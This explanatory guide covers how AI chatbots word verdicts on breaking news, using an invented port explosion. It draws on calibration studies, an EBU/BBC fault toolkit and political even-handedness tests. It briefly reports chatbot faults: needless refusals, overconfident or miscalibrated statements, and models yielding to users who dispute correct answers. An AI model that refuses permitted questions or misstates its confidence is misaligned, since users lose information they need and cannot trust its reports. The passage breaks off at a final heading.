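In the port example, the model had mixed evidence at 06:00. The port authority had confirmed an explosion without giving a cause, a named crane operator said he had seen a drone, and an unnamed official blamed a fuel leak. If a user then asked "Did a drone hit the port?", the model could answer in at least five ways.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Flat verdict | "Yes, a drone hit the port." |
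| Verdict with stated confidence | "The chance that it was a drone is about 50%." |
| Attributed report | "A crane operator told local radio that he saw a drone." |
| "Not yet established", with reasons | "The cause isn't established. One witness saw a drone, but nobody has found wreckage or released footage." |
| Refusal | "I can't comment on ongoing events." |

### The case for and against each form

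A flat verdict is the easiest to understand, and it is often the right choice. Once the port authority has confirmed an explosion, "Yes, there was an explosion" is better than a hedged answer, which would suggest a doubt that doesn't exist. But a flat verdict looks the same whether the evidence is strong or weak, so the user can't tell which verdicts to check.

When a chatbot states its confidence, users can apply their own standards. A 50% chance that a drone was involved may be enough for a reporter to start making calls, but not for someone to forward the story. But the number is useful only if the model is well calibrated and the reader knows what the number describes.

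Labels such as "mostly true" measure how much of a claim is right, and they are hard for models to assign. In a PolitiFact experiment described by Stanford Cyber Policy Center, 15 models assigned one of six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", to more than 6,000 claims. From their own knowledge, they reached macro F1 scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3, and extra reasoning added 0.06 on average. A chatbot can avoid such labels by splitting the claim and giving a verdict on each part.

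An attributed report stays accurate even if the witness was mistaken. However, a model can use attribution to avoid the question while still spreading a rumour, as in "Posts say a drone hit the port". Attribution helps most when it includes how the source could know, so "a crane operator who was working at the port" is more useful than "a witness".

"Not yet established" is often the only accurate verdict in the first hour, but models can overuse it, and it is wrong once investigators have published their findings. A chatbot that gives this verdict should explain why the claim is unsettled, because inconclusive answers can lower trust in true claims as well as false ones. A user who reads that nobody has examined the site yet is less likely to take the answer as a polite "no".

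Refusing to answer prevents false statements, and it makes sense for some details, such as the name of a child who was hurt. But refusing the whole question leaves the user with the viral post and nothing to compare it with, and they may suspect that the company is hiding something. Answering "not yet established" also avoids false statements, while still giving the user the confirmed facts.

One reply can combine several of these forms. It can state flatly that there was an explosion, attribute the drone sighting to its source, and say the cause isn't established.

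### What public broadcasters count as a good answer

The EBU and the BBC based a guide for developers on the faults their journalists found in chatbot answers. In that guide, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist (2025) write that a good answer to a news question should be accurate, give the necessary context, separate opinion from fact, and cite sources that users can check. The context should include how certain each statement is.

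The toolkit then lists 38 types of fault, with examples. Several concern how a chatbot words its verdict.

| Fault | Example from the toolkit |
|---|---|
| Over-confident tone | ChatGPT declared in its own voice that Marine Le Pen's situation was a turning point in French politics |
| Sensitivity to the user's phrasing | When asked whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, chatbots agreed and seemed to adapt the answer to the user's country |
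| Needless refusal | Copilot called a major Norwegian criminal case, in which a doctor was accused of abusing patients, "off-limits" |
| Opinion presented as fact | Copilot repeated the White House's account of how it set tariffs, which several economists had disputed, without attribution |
| Silence treated as denial | Perplexity found nothing about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk on a Georgian broadcaster's site, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't made one |
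| Breach of press ethics | ChatGPT named a young victim whom Norwegian media had generally left anonymous |
| Inappropriate tone | Gemini told a user who asked about NASA's stranded astronauts that the idea was a misconception, and suggested science fiction films as a source of the confusion |

There is little evidence on how the phrasing of a question affects the answer. According to the toolkit, the study wasn't designed to test this, and the trade-war answers came from different chatbots as well as different countries. A developer can test it by asking "Did a drone hit the port?", "Why did a drone hit the port?" and "The drone story is fake, isn't it?" The wording of the replies may differ, but the verdict should stay the same.

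The toolkit also doesn't cover how to weigh one fault against another. If a developer penalises only over-confidence, the chatbot will probably refuse more often, and it will guess more often if the developer penalises only refusals. To balance the two, the developer has to estimate how much worse a wrong verdict is than no verdict.

### When to commit

The scoring rule that penalises wrong answers in a test also tells a model when to give a verdict. If a right verdict is worth 1, a wrong one costs *c* and abstaining is worth 0, the model should commit when its probability *p* of being right meets the condition

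*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

With *c* = 3, the threshold is 75%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use the same rule for tests of language models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They stress that the harm from an error depends on the situation. For example, a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. They note that OpenAI's own rules rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying by how much.

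The values of *c* below are illustrative.

| Verdict | *c* | Commit above |
|---|---|---|
| The explosion happened at 03:40 | 1 | 50% |
| The port has closed | 3 | 75% |
| A drone attacked the port | 9 | 90% |
| A named person launched the drone | 49 | 98% |
| The smoke is safe to breathe | 99 | 99% |

A false accusation does serious harm, and most of it falls on someone who never used the chatbot. The accused person can receive threats or lose a job, and a later correction may not undo this. The harm also grows with the number of users, since the chatbot may repeat the accusation to thousands of people.

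On safety questions, some errors do more harm than others. If the model wrongly calls the smoke safe, people may breathe in something toxic, whereas if it wrongly tells them to stay indoors, they lose a few hours. Suppose going out in toxic smoke is 50 times as harmful as staying in unnecessarily. Staying in is then better whenever the chance of toxic smoke is above 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%. The model can therefore advise users to stay indoors long before it has enough evidence to call the smoke toxic.

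The value of abstaining can also differ from 0. If it is *a*, the threshold becomes (*c* + *a*)/(1 + *c*). An abstention that explains what is and isn't known might be worth 0.4, which raises the threshold from 75% to 85% when *c* is 3 and gives the model less reason to guess. A bare refusal that sends the user back to a false post might be worth −0.4, which lowers the threshold to 65%.

#### Teaching a model to use the threshold

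Because most test scores reward guessing, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four models with 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The models made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so they did worse on a test that counted only right answers. The check can also fail on breaking news, because two answers drawn from the same false page will agree.

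Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), suggests the wording "Answer only if you are > t confident", where *t* is the threshold. (It gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model may not follow such an instruction. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites an earlier attempt to train models on stated thresholds, which failed to make them behave differently at different thresholds, and proposes a training method meant to fix this. Developers can test a model by asking it the same news questions with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. As the threshold rises, the model should answer fewer questions, and a larger share of its answers should be right.

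The choice of *c* can change which model looks best. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which amounts to *c* = 1. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and its published figures imply that it got about 58.6% right and 4.6% wrong. With *c* = 3, the same answers would give Carbon about 45 points and Fable about 2. Fable might abstain more if the prompt stated the higher penalty, and recall isn't the same skill as judging fresh news. But a score that assumes a 50% threshold is still a poor basis for choosing a model to use with a 75% threshold.

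### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

The threshold works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 with their accuracy on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

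Models were most overconfident on hard questions. In one task, they guessed the age at which a person would die and stated how confident they were that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. On easy question sets, most models were underconfident. Breaking news is hard because the evidence is poor, so a model that gives a verdict whenever its confidence reaches 75% may be right much less than 75% of the time.

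Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better on the age task. They averaged 53.5% confidence and a score of 54.2%, while the other models averaged 66.5% confidence and a score of 52.8%.

Results for newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions, three times each. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. A model that states 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guessed blindly and stated 25% would average 0.1875.

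Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, while five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models, did worst, at 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The volunteer's accuracy was only 70.5%, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the volunteer almost matched its Brier score by being more realistic about which answers were wrong.

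Fifty of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models usually gave about 25% confidence on these. That is encouraging for breaking news, but guessing is harder to recognise when the question is about a rumour with forty web pages behind it.

#### Confidence in ordinary wording

Most users never ask for a percentage, so the model's ordinary wording matters more. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones, so a hedge was a real but weak sign of error.

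The 75.3% probably overstates the problem. Sadi and colleagues counted "likely" as unhedged, together with plain statements, and they told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. The models also couldn't search the web.

Sadi and colleagues also removed the subject from each question, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification, or declined, about a third of the time. Otherwise they picked a subject and answered. Of those answers, 52.0% were wrong, and the models mentioned the missing context or the subject they had assumed in only 5.7%. A user who asks "How many died in the explosion?" in a week with two explosions faces the same risk, so the reply should name the place and date.

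Models may be able to express their doubts better than they do. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain a well-calibrated internal signal of accuracy, but their stated confidence didn't follow it. Adjusting the stated confidence to match that signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Models may express doubt even less well in emotional situations. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models explained probabilities less often when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious, and both are common after an explosion.

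None of these studies tested fresh news. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) excludes claims whose truth changes over time. A developer can run this test by recording the model's confidence in each news verdict, checking the verdict a week later, and reporting the results by the age of the story.

### How readers interpret uncertainty

Even a well-calibrated model can mislead if readers interpret its words differently. People assign quite different probabilities to words such as "likely". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models broadly follow human usage but assign such words higher probabilities than people do. The models varied most on "possible". If a model is 70% sure and picks a word it rates at 70%, readers will tend to take it as less than 70%.

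One remedy is to fix the meaning of each word in advance. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this with a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". The wording then matches how people interpret it on average, but individual readers will still disagree about what "likely" means.

Numbers are more precise than vague caveats and seem to reduce trust less. The best evidence comes from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw either a range or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

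Across four online experiments, the vague sentence lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations, while the range lowered it by only 0.15. Adding just "estimated" or "around" had no detectable effect on how uncertain people thought the figure was, so a model that writes "an estimated 12 deaths" probably hasn't warned readers that the count is uncertain.

The researchers repeated the test on the live BBC News website in October 2019 with 1,531 readers. Readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% thought the figure less certain than those who saw no range, but trusted it no less. A later study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found that vague caveats lowered trust more than ranges did, and advises against phrases such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

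These were official statistics with calculated margins of error, which early death tolls don't have. If police have confirmed three deaths and an anonymous post mentions twelve, "between 3 and 12 deaths" makes the post look like part of an official estimate. The reply should give the police figure and say it may rise. Percentages have a similar drawback. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence* warns that users may trust a precise number too much even when the model is well calibrated on average.

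Hedges, like flags, help only if they are on the weak answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people worked on a task with an AI partner. When the researchers hedged only wrong answers, people accepted 34% of those answers, down from 59%, and accepted right ones almost as often as before. When the AI's own uncertainty determined the hedges, 13 of the 42 were on right answers, and acceptance of right and wrong answers fell by similar amounts. Neither fall was statistically significant, and the numbers are small.

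### Three answers about the port

Journalists deal with the same problem mainly through attribution. They usually attribute a fact they haven't confirmed themselves, say how the source knows it, and drop the attribution once nobody seriously disputes the fact. They also credit the organisation that did the reporting. The toolkit criticises Perplexity for writing "According to RTBF" about articles the Belgian broadcaster had taken almost entirely from news agencies.

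In each example below, the user asks whether a drone hit the port, and the reply applies these habits. Some details are invented. Each reply gives the time of the evidence, the established facts, the source of each disputed claim, and what would settle the rest.

At 04:00 on Monday, twenty minutes after the explosion, the model finds a post by the fire service and an anonymous post about a drone:

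>> "As of 04:00, I can't tell whether it was a drone. The fire service confirmed an explosion at the port at 03:52 and asked people to stay away. It hasn't given a cause or said whether anyone is hurt. The drone claim comes from an anonymous post with no evidence. Footage of the explosion or findings from the site could settle it."

The model reports the explosion as fact because the fire service has crews at the scene. It passes on the safety advice before the cause is known.

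At 09:40, six hours after the explosion, more people have spoken:

> "As of 09:40, the cause isn't established. A crane operator told local radio that he saw a drone just before the explosion. An unnamed official said on a pro-government channel that a fuel leak caused it, and inspectors did record a leak at the port last month. Most other reports of a drone repeat one anonymous post. The hospital says it is treating three workers. Investigators are at the site, and drone wreckage or the port's camera footage could settle the cause."

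This reply avoids false balance by giving the evidence for each explanation.

By Thursday morning, the model can commit:

> "No, the evidence now points to a fuel leak. Investigators said on Wednesday that leaking fuel caught fire at a pump and that they found no drone parts. Footage from a ship's camera, which two news agencies have verified, also shows the fire starting at the pump. The crane operator still says he saw a drone. One of the three injured workers has died. The investigators' full report, due next month, should explain why nobody repaired the leak."

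The ship's footage matters because it is independent of the investigators, who work for a government that would rather the finding be an accident than an attack. A model that still answered "not yet established" on Thursday would give too much weight to a single eyewitness.

#### When the user wants a yes or no

Suppose the user replies to the 09:40 answer, "Just tell me yes or no. Was it a drone?" The model could say:

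> "I can't give you a reliable yes or no yet. One witness says he saw a drone, but nobody has found wreckage or released footage. If you're deciding whether to share the story, I'd wait for the investigators."

This reply is shorter than the first and addresses a decision the user may be about to make. The user's insistence adds no evidence, so the verdict shouldn't change. If the user asks for a best guess, the chatbot can say that the chances look roughly even and that this estimate rests mostly on one witness. It shouldn't guess which person or group sent a drone, because an accusation requires much stronger evidence.

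Sometimes a yes or no is the right answer. If the user asks whether there was an explosion, and there was, the model should answer "Yes" and can add the source in the next sentence.

### Correcting an answer that people have already read

A newspaper can correct an online article and add a note saying what was wrong. A news agency can send a correction to the outlets that received the story, and live pages show the time of each update. A chatbot normally has no comparable way to correct a reply that the user has already read and perhaps forwarded.

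The first answer should therefore give the time and source in the same sentence as any fact that may change, because people often copy a single sentence or crop a screenshot. "At 09:40, the hospital was treating three workers" will still be true on Thursday, after one of them has died, but "Three people are injured" will not. Developers can check for this by reading each sentence of a reply on its own and asking whether it would mislead someone a day later.

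Chatbots should also say when a prediction was made. The toolkit describes an answer from June 2025 in which Copilot said that NASA's astronauts were expected to return in February, when they were already back.

If police or investigators have announced a briefing, the first answer can also include the time so the user knows when to check again. A link to the fire service's updates helps users follow the story too, though few will open it.

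If the user returns to the conversation, the model should start with what has changed. The explanation depends on the reason for the change.

| Reason | What the model could say |
|---|---|
| The model misjudged its sources | "At 06:00 I told you a drone had hit the port. That was a mistake. I counted several reports as confirmation, but they all repeated one anonymous post." |
| A source corrected itself | "I told you the hospital was treating three workers. The hospital now says it was five." |
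| The situation changed | "One of the three injured workers has died since my last answer." |

Distinguishing the model's own mistakes from new developments helps users decide how much to trust the next answer. Describing a mistake as "new information" hides a reason to be more careful, while apologising for every update makes ordinary developments look like errors. If the user has probably shared the wrong answer, the model can add a one-sentence correction for them to forward.

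A model in a new conversation may not have access to its earlier answers. If a user pastes an old answer and asks why it was wrong, the model shouldn't deny having written it or invent a reason for the mistake. It can compare the pasted text with the current evidence and say which statements no longer hold.

A developer could also show a notice when someone reopens a conversation that contains an outdated verdict. This would reach some people who never ask again. However, the company would have to track who had asked about which event, which raises privacy concerns, and a mistaken notice could replace a right answer with a wrong one. Notices would make most sense at first for false accusations and wrong safety advice, after a person has checked the correction.

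A reviewer can also test how well a model acknowledges and explains its corrections by asking repeated questions about a developing event in one conversation. For each changed fact, the reviewer records whether the model mentions the old version and gives the right reason for the change. The reviewer should also dispute some correct answers without offering evidence, because a model that changes those is only giving in to the user.

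## Whether to correct a user who believes the model is neutral

After a port explosion, a user writes, "A government channel says it was a fuel leak and the opposition says it was a drone. You have no side, so just tell me who is right." The evidence doesn't settle the question yet, so the model should decline to say who is right. But the user would trust the model's verdict because they believe it has no side. That belief is partly wrong, and the model has to decide whether to correct it.

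### What the user gets right and wrong

The user is mostly right that the model has no stake in the outcome. It belongs to no party and gains nothing if investigators find a drone. But its developer may have a stake in some stories. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) points to growing campaign donations by AI companies and their executives, and to a "QuitGPT" movement among left-wing organisers. Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology and attempting "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to its own advantage. These interests have little to do with a port explosion, but they matter for a story about an AI law or a candidate who supports one.

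The user may instead mean that the model treats both sides alike. Recent models come close to this in tests, at least on American policy debates. There is much less reason to believe that the model draws on balanced sources, because chatbots cite quite different outlets for the same event and the user can't see what a search left out.

A model could be neutral in any of these senses and still not know what exploded. Assuming that a neutral model can settle the question is therefore a bigger mistake than believing the model is neutral. The model can correct that assumption by describing the evidence, without discussing itself.

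In their 2025 position paper *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher and colleagues argue that developers can approximate neutrality but never fully achieve it, because it is subjective and because training data, algorithms and users all introduce bias. Even in a one-sentence answer about the port, the model has to choose between "explosion" and "attack", decide whether to mention last month's fuel leak, and put one account first. Each choice slightly favours somebody, but some choices are clearly better than others. "Explosion", unlike "attack", is accurate whatever the cause.

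If no source can be fully neutral, the disclaimer "I'm not fully neutral" is true of every chatbot, newspaper and witness, so it gives the user no reason to doubt one answer more than another. A useful correction gives a specific reason for doubt, such as that nine of the ten pages about a drone trace back to one anonymous post.

### Testing whether a model treats both sides alike

Anthropic, which develops Claude, measures even-handedness with pairs of prompts that approach the same topic from opposing political positions. One prompt might ask for a defence of Democratic healthcare policy and the other for a defence of Republican healthcare policy. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 such pairs, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence.

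A language model then grades the answers. The main score, for even-handedness, depends on whether both answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly. The grader also records whether each answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refused the request.

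| Published | Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 89% |
| November 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 94.9% |
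| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.3% |

The April scores come from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), and the September scores come from its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has since replaced both models, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November.

If the score is the share of pairs that pass, Mythos 5.1 failed about 23 of the 1,350 pairs, compared with about 69 for Mythos 5. The improvement came from requests to write humorous stories that argue a political position or to persuade the user of one. Someone who asks what happened at a port wants neither, so the gain probably matters little for breaking news. The fall in refusals, from 5.1% to 2.1%, may matter more, because a needless refusal leaves the user with only the rumour.

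Differences of a few points between the rows mean little. In November 2025 Anthropic tested Claude with its usual hidden instructions, which tell it to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. The September scores are for Claude without those instructions, and Anthropic also updates the test between releases. Llama 4's score is low enough that these differences in testing probably don't explain all of it.

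In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. When Anthropic compared its grades with those of other models, it agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Higher agreement among models doesn't show that their idea of fairness is right. The 8% disagreement with GPT-5 is several times larger than Mythos 5.1's 1.7% failure rate, so the last few points of Mythos 5.1's score may depend on which model does the grading.

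According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, one cause of disagreement was that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A test of news answers has to catch this, because it is biased to answer one side's supporters fully and politely evade the other's.

#### What the test leaves out

Anthropic acknowledges that the test focuses on current US politics and looks at one answer to one short prompt. A larger gap for breaking news is that the score compares two answers with each other and not with the facts, so two equally detailed essays could pass even if both contained false claims.

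Suppose one user asks why a drone attacked the port and another asks why the fuel leak happened. At 09:40, similar answers would fit the evidence fairly well. By Thursday, investigators have traced the fire to leaking fuel, and a model that still argued both accounts with equal strength could score well on neutrality while misleading everyone who believed a drone was responsible. On a factual question, the model should apply the same standard of evidence to both sides, which should produce unequal answers when the evidence is unequal.

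The test also doesn't grade the choice of sources. Anthropic separately tests whether Claude searches at all. Across more than 600 prompts about the 2026 US midterm elections, Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. Those rates are reassuring about stale answers, but they don't measure which outlets the models read or how they weighed them.

A developer could adapt the paired method to fresh events by swapping the parties. The tester writes a set of reports in which, say, a local politician has been arrested, gives the model the same number and type of sources each time, and changes only the politician's party. The events have to be invented and the search tool switched off, or the model could look up who was really arrested. A model that treats the parties alike should usually give the same verdict in both versions. Some verdicts will differ by chance, but these should split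 about evenly between the parties. If *d* pairs have different verdicts, the number that go against one party should fall within

*d*/2 ± 1.96 × √*d*/2

about 95% of the time. With 40 such pairs, that is 14 to 26. If 28 of the 40 went against the same party, the developer would have good reason to suspect a slant.

#### How neutral models seem to users

DiGiuseppe and Robison cite research by Rozado, by Motoki and colleagues, and by Westwood and colleagues suggesting that language models tend to lean left when they discuss American political issues. A model can lean this way and still score high on even-handedness, because it can write equally good essays for both sides on request but favor one side when a neutral question leaves the choice of facts and words open. Questions about breaking news are usually open in this way.

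Users also differ in how much bias they see. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked participants after a conversation whether ChatGPT was politically biased. Among those who had received no warning about bias, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their own party, although most participants didn't have strong opinions. A short warning made members of both parties more likely to think this, and the gap between them was no longer statistically significant.

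A developer therefore can't use a score from model graders to predict how fair users will find the answers. To predict that, the developer needs people with different politics to rate answers to the kind of question they would ask.

### What developers and governments ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and judgement the company wants Claude to have. It says that people across the political spectrum should see Claude as fair, and that people's trust in AI should depend on whether the trust is warranted. These aims conflict in the case of the user at 09:40. Saying nothing is the easiest way to keep seeming fair, but the user is about to rely on a verdict for a reason that doesn't support it, so their trust doesn't depend on whether it is warranted.

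Under Anthropic's more detailed guidance, Claude should be factually accurate, prefer neutral terms, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Claude should apply the last rule carefully to breaking news, where there is no consensus because nobody has finished examining the evidence. Listing perspectives can then easily create false balance.

Anthropic has also trained Claude on written character traits, including a statement that it isn't the model's place to push people to challenge their perspectives. A broad reading of this could discourage Claude from correcting a user who believes it is neutral. That reading is probably mistaken, because how a chatbot gets its information is a factual matter, not a political one. Still, a developer that trains a model to hold back on politics should check that the model hasn't also become reluctant to correct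 users' mistakes about it.

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an early 2025 version, lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule, meaning a default that users or app developers can explicitly override. According to the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), ways to reduce the harm from factual errors include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

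OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report a later, more directly relevant update. On 18 August 2026, the company clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes apply here, because "You have no side" is a partly unsupported premise and no model can settle a dispute before anyone has the evidence. But models don't always follow published rules. OpenAI reports that its later GPT-5 models complied with the Model Spec at rates in the mid-to-high 80s, measured across all the Spec's rules for text conversations.

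A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", bars US federal agencies from buying AI systems that, in words quoted by Fortune, "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Its first principle, truth-seeking, includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Its second, ideological neutrality, means that developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, Reuters reported that vendors would have to measure political bias to sell to the government.

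These rules don't cover what a chatbot tells the public, but companies sell similar models to the government and the public. A model could say that the cause of the port explosion wasn't established and comply with both principles, and neither would require it to say it isn't neutral. The order's main example of an ideological agenda is diversity, equity and inclusion, so its critics can call the order partisan. This supports Fisher and colleagues' point that people disagree about what neutrality is.

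### What a warning about bias costs

The best evidence on telling users that a chatbot may be biased comes from an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that immigration takes jobs from natives. Each participant had a three-round conversation about one such belief with ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' view while remaining truthful.

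Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four randomly assigned screens. The control group saw a blank screen. A second group read that AI models can be biased, without being told in which direction, and that AI companies try to correct this. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favouring the opposing party. One of these two groups saw a stronger warning, which also discussed the possible politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and included a picture of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was likely to dislike.

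| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1.20 | – |
| Biased against the participant's party | 0.93 | 23% (95% interval 9–35%) |
| The same, with Altman's politics and picture | 0.86 | 28% (95% interval 16–40%) |

The warnings also made complete changes of mind less common. In the control group, 34.4% of participants abandoned the mistaken belief, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strong warning. The strong-warning group was also slightly less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. Even so, nearly three-quarters of the average effect remained after a warning designed to be damaging.

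Both directed warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the undirected one. People seem to discount a chatbot more when told that it is biased against them than when told that it is imperfect. But the undirected warning also said that companies try to correct the bias, and this reassurance may have weakened the warning's effect. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare the transcripts and found little sign that the warning made participants disengage, either by writing less or by dismissing ChatGPT's points. Those who saw the strong warning wrote more and argued more. This is a mixed result for developers, because users who argue are making an effort but aren't necessarily checking the answer, and they can argue well against a correct one.

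The researchers gave Republicans and Democrats opposite warnings about the same model, and the effect on the two groups didn't differ significantly. A warning can therefore lower trust whether or not it is accurate. Any politician or competitor can issue one, and a developer can't prevent that by keeping quiet about bias.

#### What the experiment can't show

The researchers gave the warnings before the conversation began. A chatbot that volunteers a limitation partway through a useful answer may lose less trust because it seems more honest, or it may lose more because users take the statement as an admission of fault.

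The experiment was also about economics, and ChatGPT always argued for the consensus of economists, which counted as the correct answer. Any drop in persuasion therefore counted as a drop in accuracy. A disclosure is mainly meant to protect users from wrong answers, and the experiment was designed without any. It also involved long-standing beliefs, which people may defend harder than a guess about an explosion that happened six hours ago.

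The result doesn't necessarily conflict with He and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's politics made little difference to whether people accepted its verdict. Participants in that study got short verdicts with sources. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants had just read that a supposedly general chatbot favoured the other party, and then went through three rounds of persuasion.

#### General warnings and specific ones

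The rule for when to commit to a verdict can also be used to judge a warning. As before, *p* is the model's chance of being right and *c* the cost of a wrong answer. If a warning makes users discount every answer by the same share *r*, the average value of answering is

(1 − *r*)(*p* − *c*(1 − *p*))

If the second bracket is positive, the warning reduces a benefit. If the bracket is negative, the warning reduces the harm, but abstaining is better because it is worth 0. A general warning that lowers trust in right and wrong answers equally is therefore never the best choice under this rule.

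A warning can help if it mainly affects wrong answers. Suppose it reduces users' reliance on wrong answers by a share *w* and on right answers by a share *r*. It is then worth giving when

*c* × *w* × (1 − *p*) > *r* × *p*

With *p* = 0.8 and *c* = 3, *w* must be at least a third larger than *r*. "I may be biased" is unlikely to meet this condition because it gives users no way to tell which answers to doubt. "Most of the drone reports repeat one anonymous post" could meet it because it identifies the evidence that may be wrong.

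### Three positions on disclosure

#### Always correct the belief

The first argument for always correcting the user is honesty. The user has stated a belief about the product that is at least partly false, and the company benefits if it goes uncorrected. A newspaper that let readers believe it had no owner would be open to criticism even if every article were accurate. The model also can't predict whether the user will forget the answer or forward it to a thousand people, so it can't reliably identify the conversations in which the belief will do harm. A fixed rule avoids that guesswork, is easy to audit, and treats every user the same.

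But a fixed rule encourages the model to repeat the same sentence, which users learn to skip. It also makes the model talk about itself when someone asks whether there was an explosion and the answer is yes.

#### Correct it when the user's reliance turns on it

On this view, a user's belief that the model is neutral matters when the user is about to accept something because of it. The message at 09:40 is a clear case, because the user gives the model's neutrality as the reason for accepting its verdict, so the model would correct the belief. If someone writes, "You're neutral, so what time did the port authority make its statement?", the model would just give the time, which is on the record and doesn't depend on the model's neutrality.

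This approach uses the correction when it can change a decision, which is also the aim of trust calibration. A model can check for three signs: the user cites neutrality as a reason, the evidence leaves room for judgement, and the answer could affect other people. But the model has to apply these criteria itself and may do so unevenly. It might correct users who seem to want the cause to be a drone more often than those who seem to want it to be a fuel leak. A developer can test for this by sending the same message from supporters of each party and comparing how often the correction appears.

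#### Answer well and say nothing unless asked

The user asked about a port, not about language models, and people don't expect a librarian to disclose their politics before handing over a book. A good answer gives the evidence for each account, with its sources, and explains what is still unknown. The user can then judge the accounts without relying on anybody's neutrality, so the false belief matters much less. Leaving out the correction also makes the answer shorter and avoids the negative effect that DiGiuseppe and Robison measured.

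This works for users who read the whole answer. Others will skip the evidence and remember only the conclusion, and they may later accept a worse answer from a chatbot because they still think it is neutral. The position is also convenient for a company, which benefits from a belief it knows to be exaggerated.

#### Which to choose

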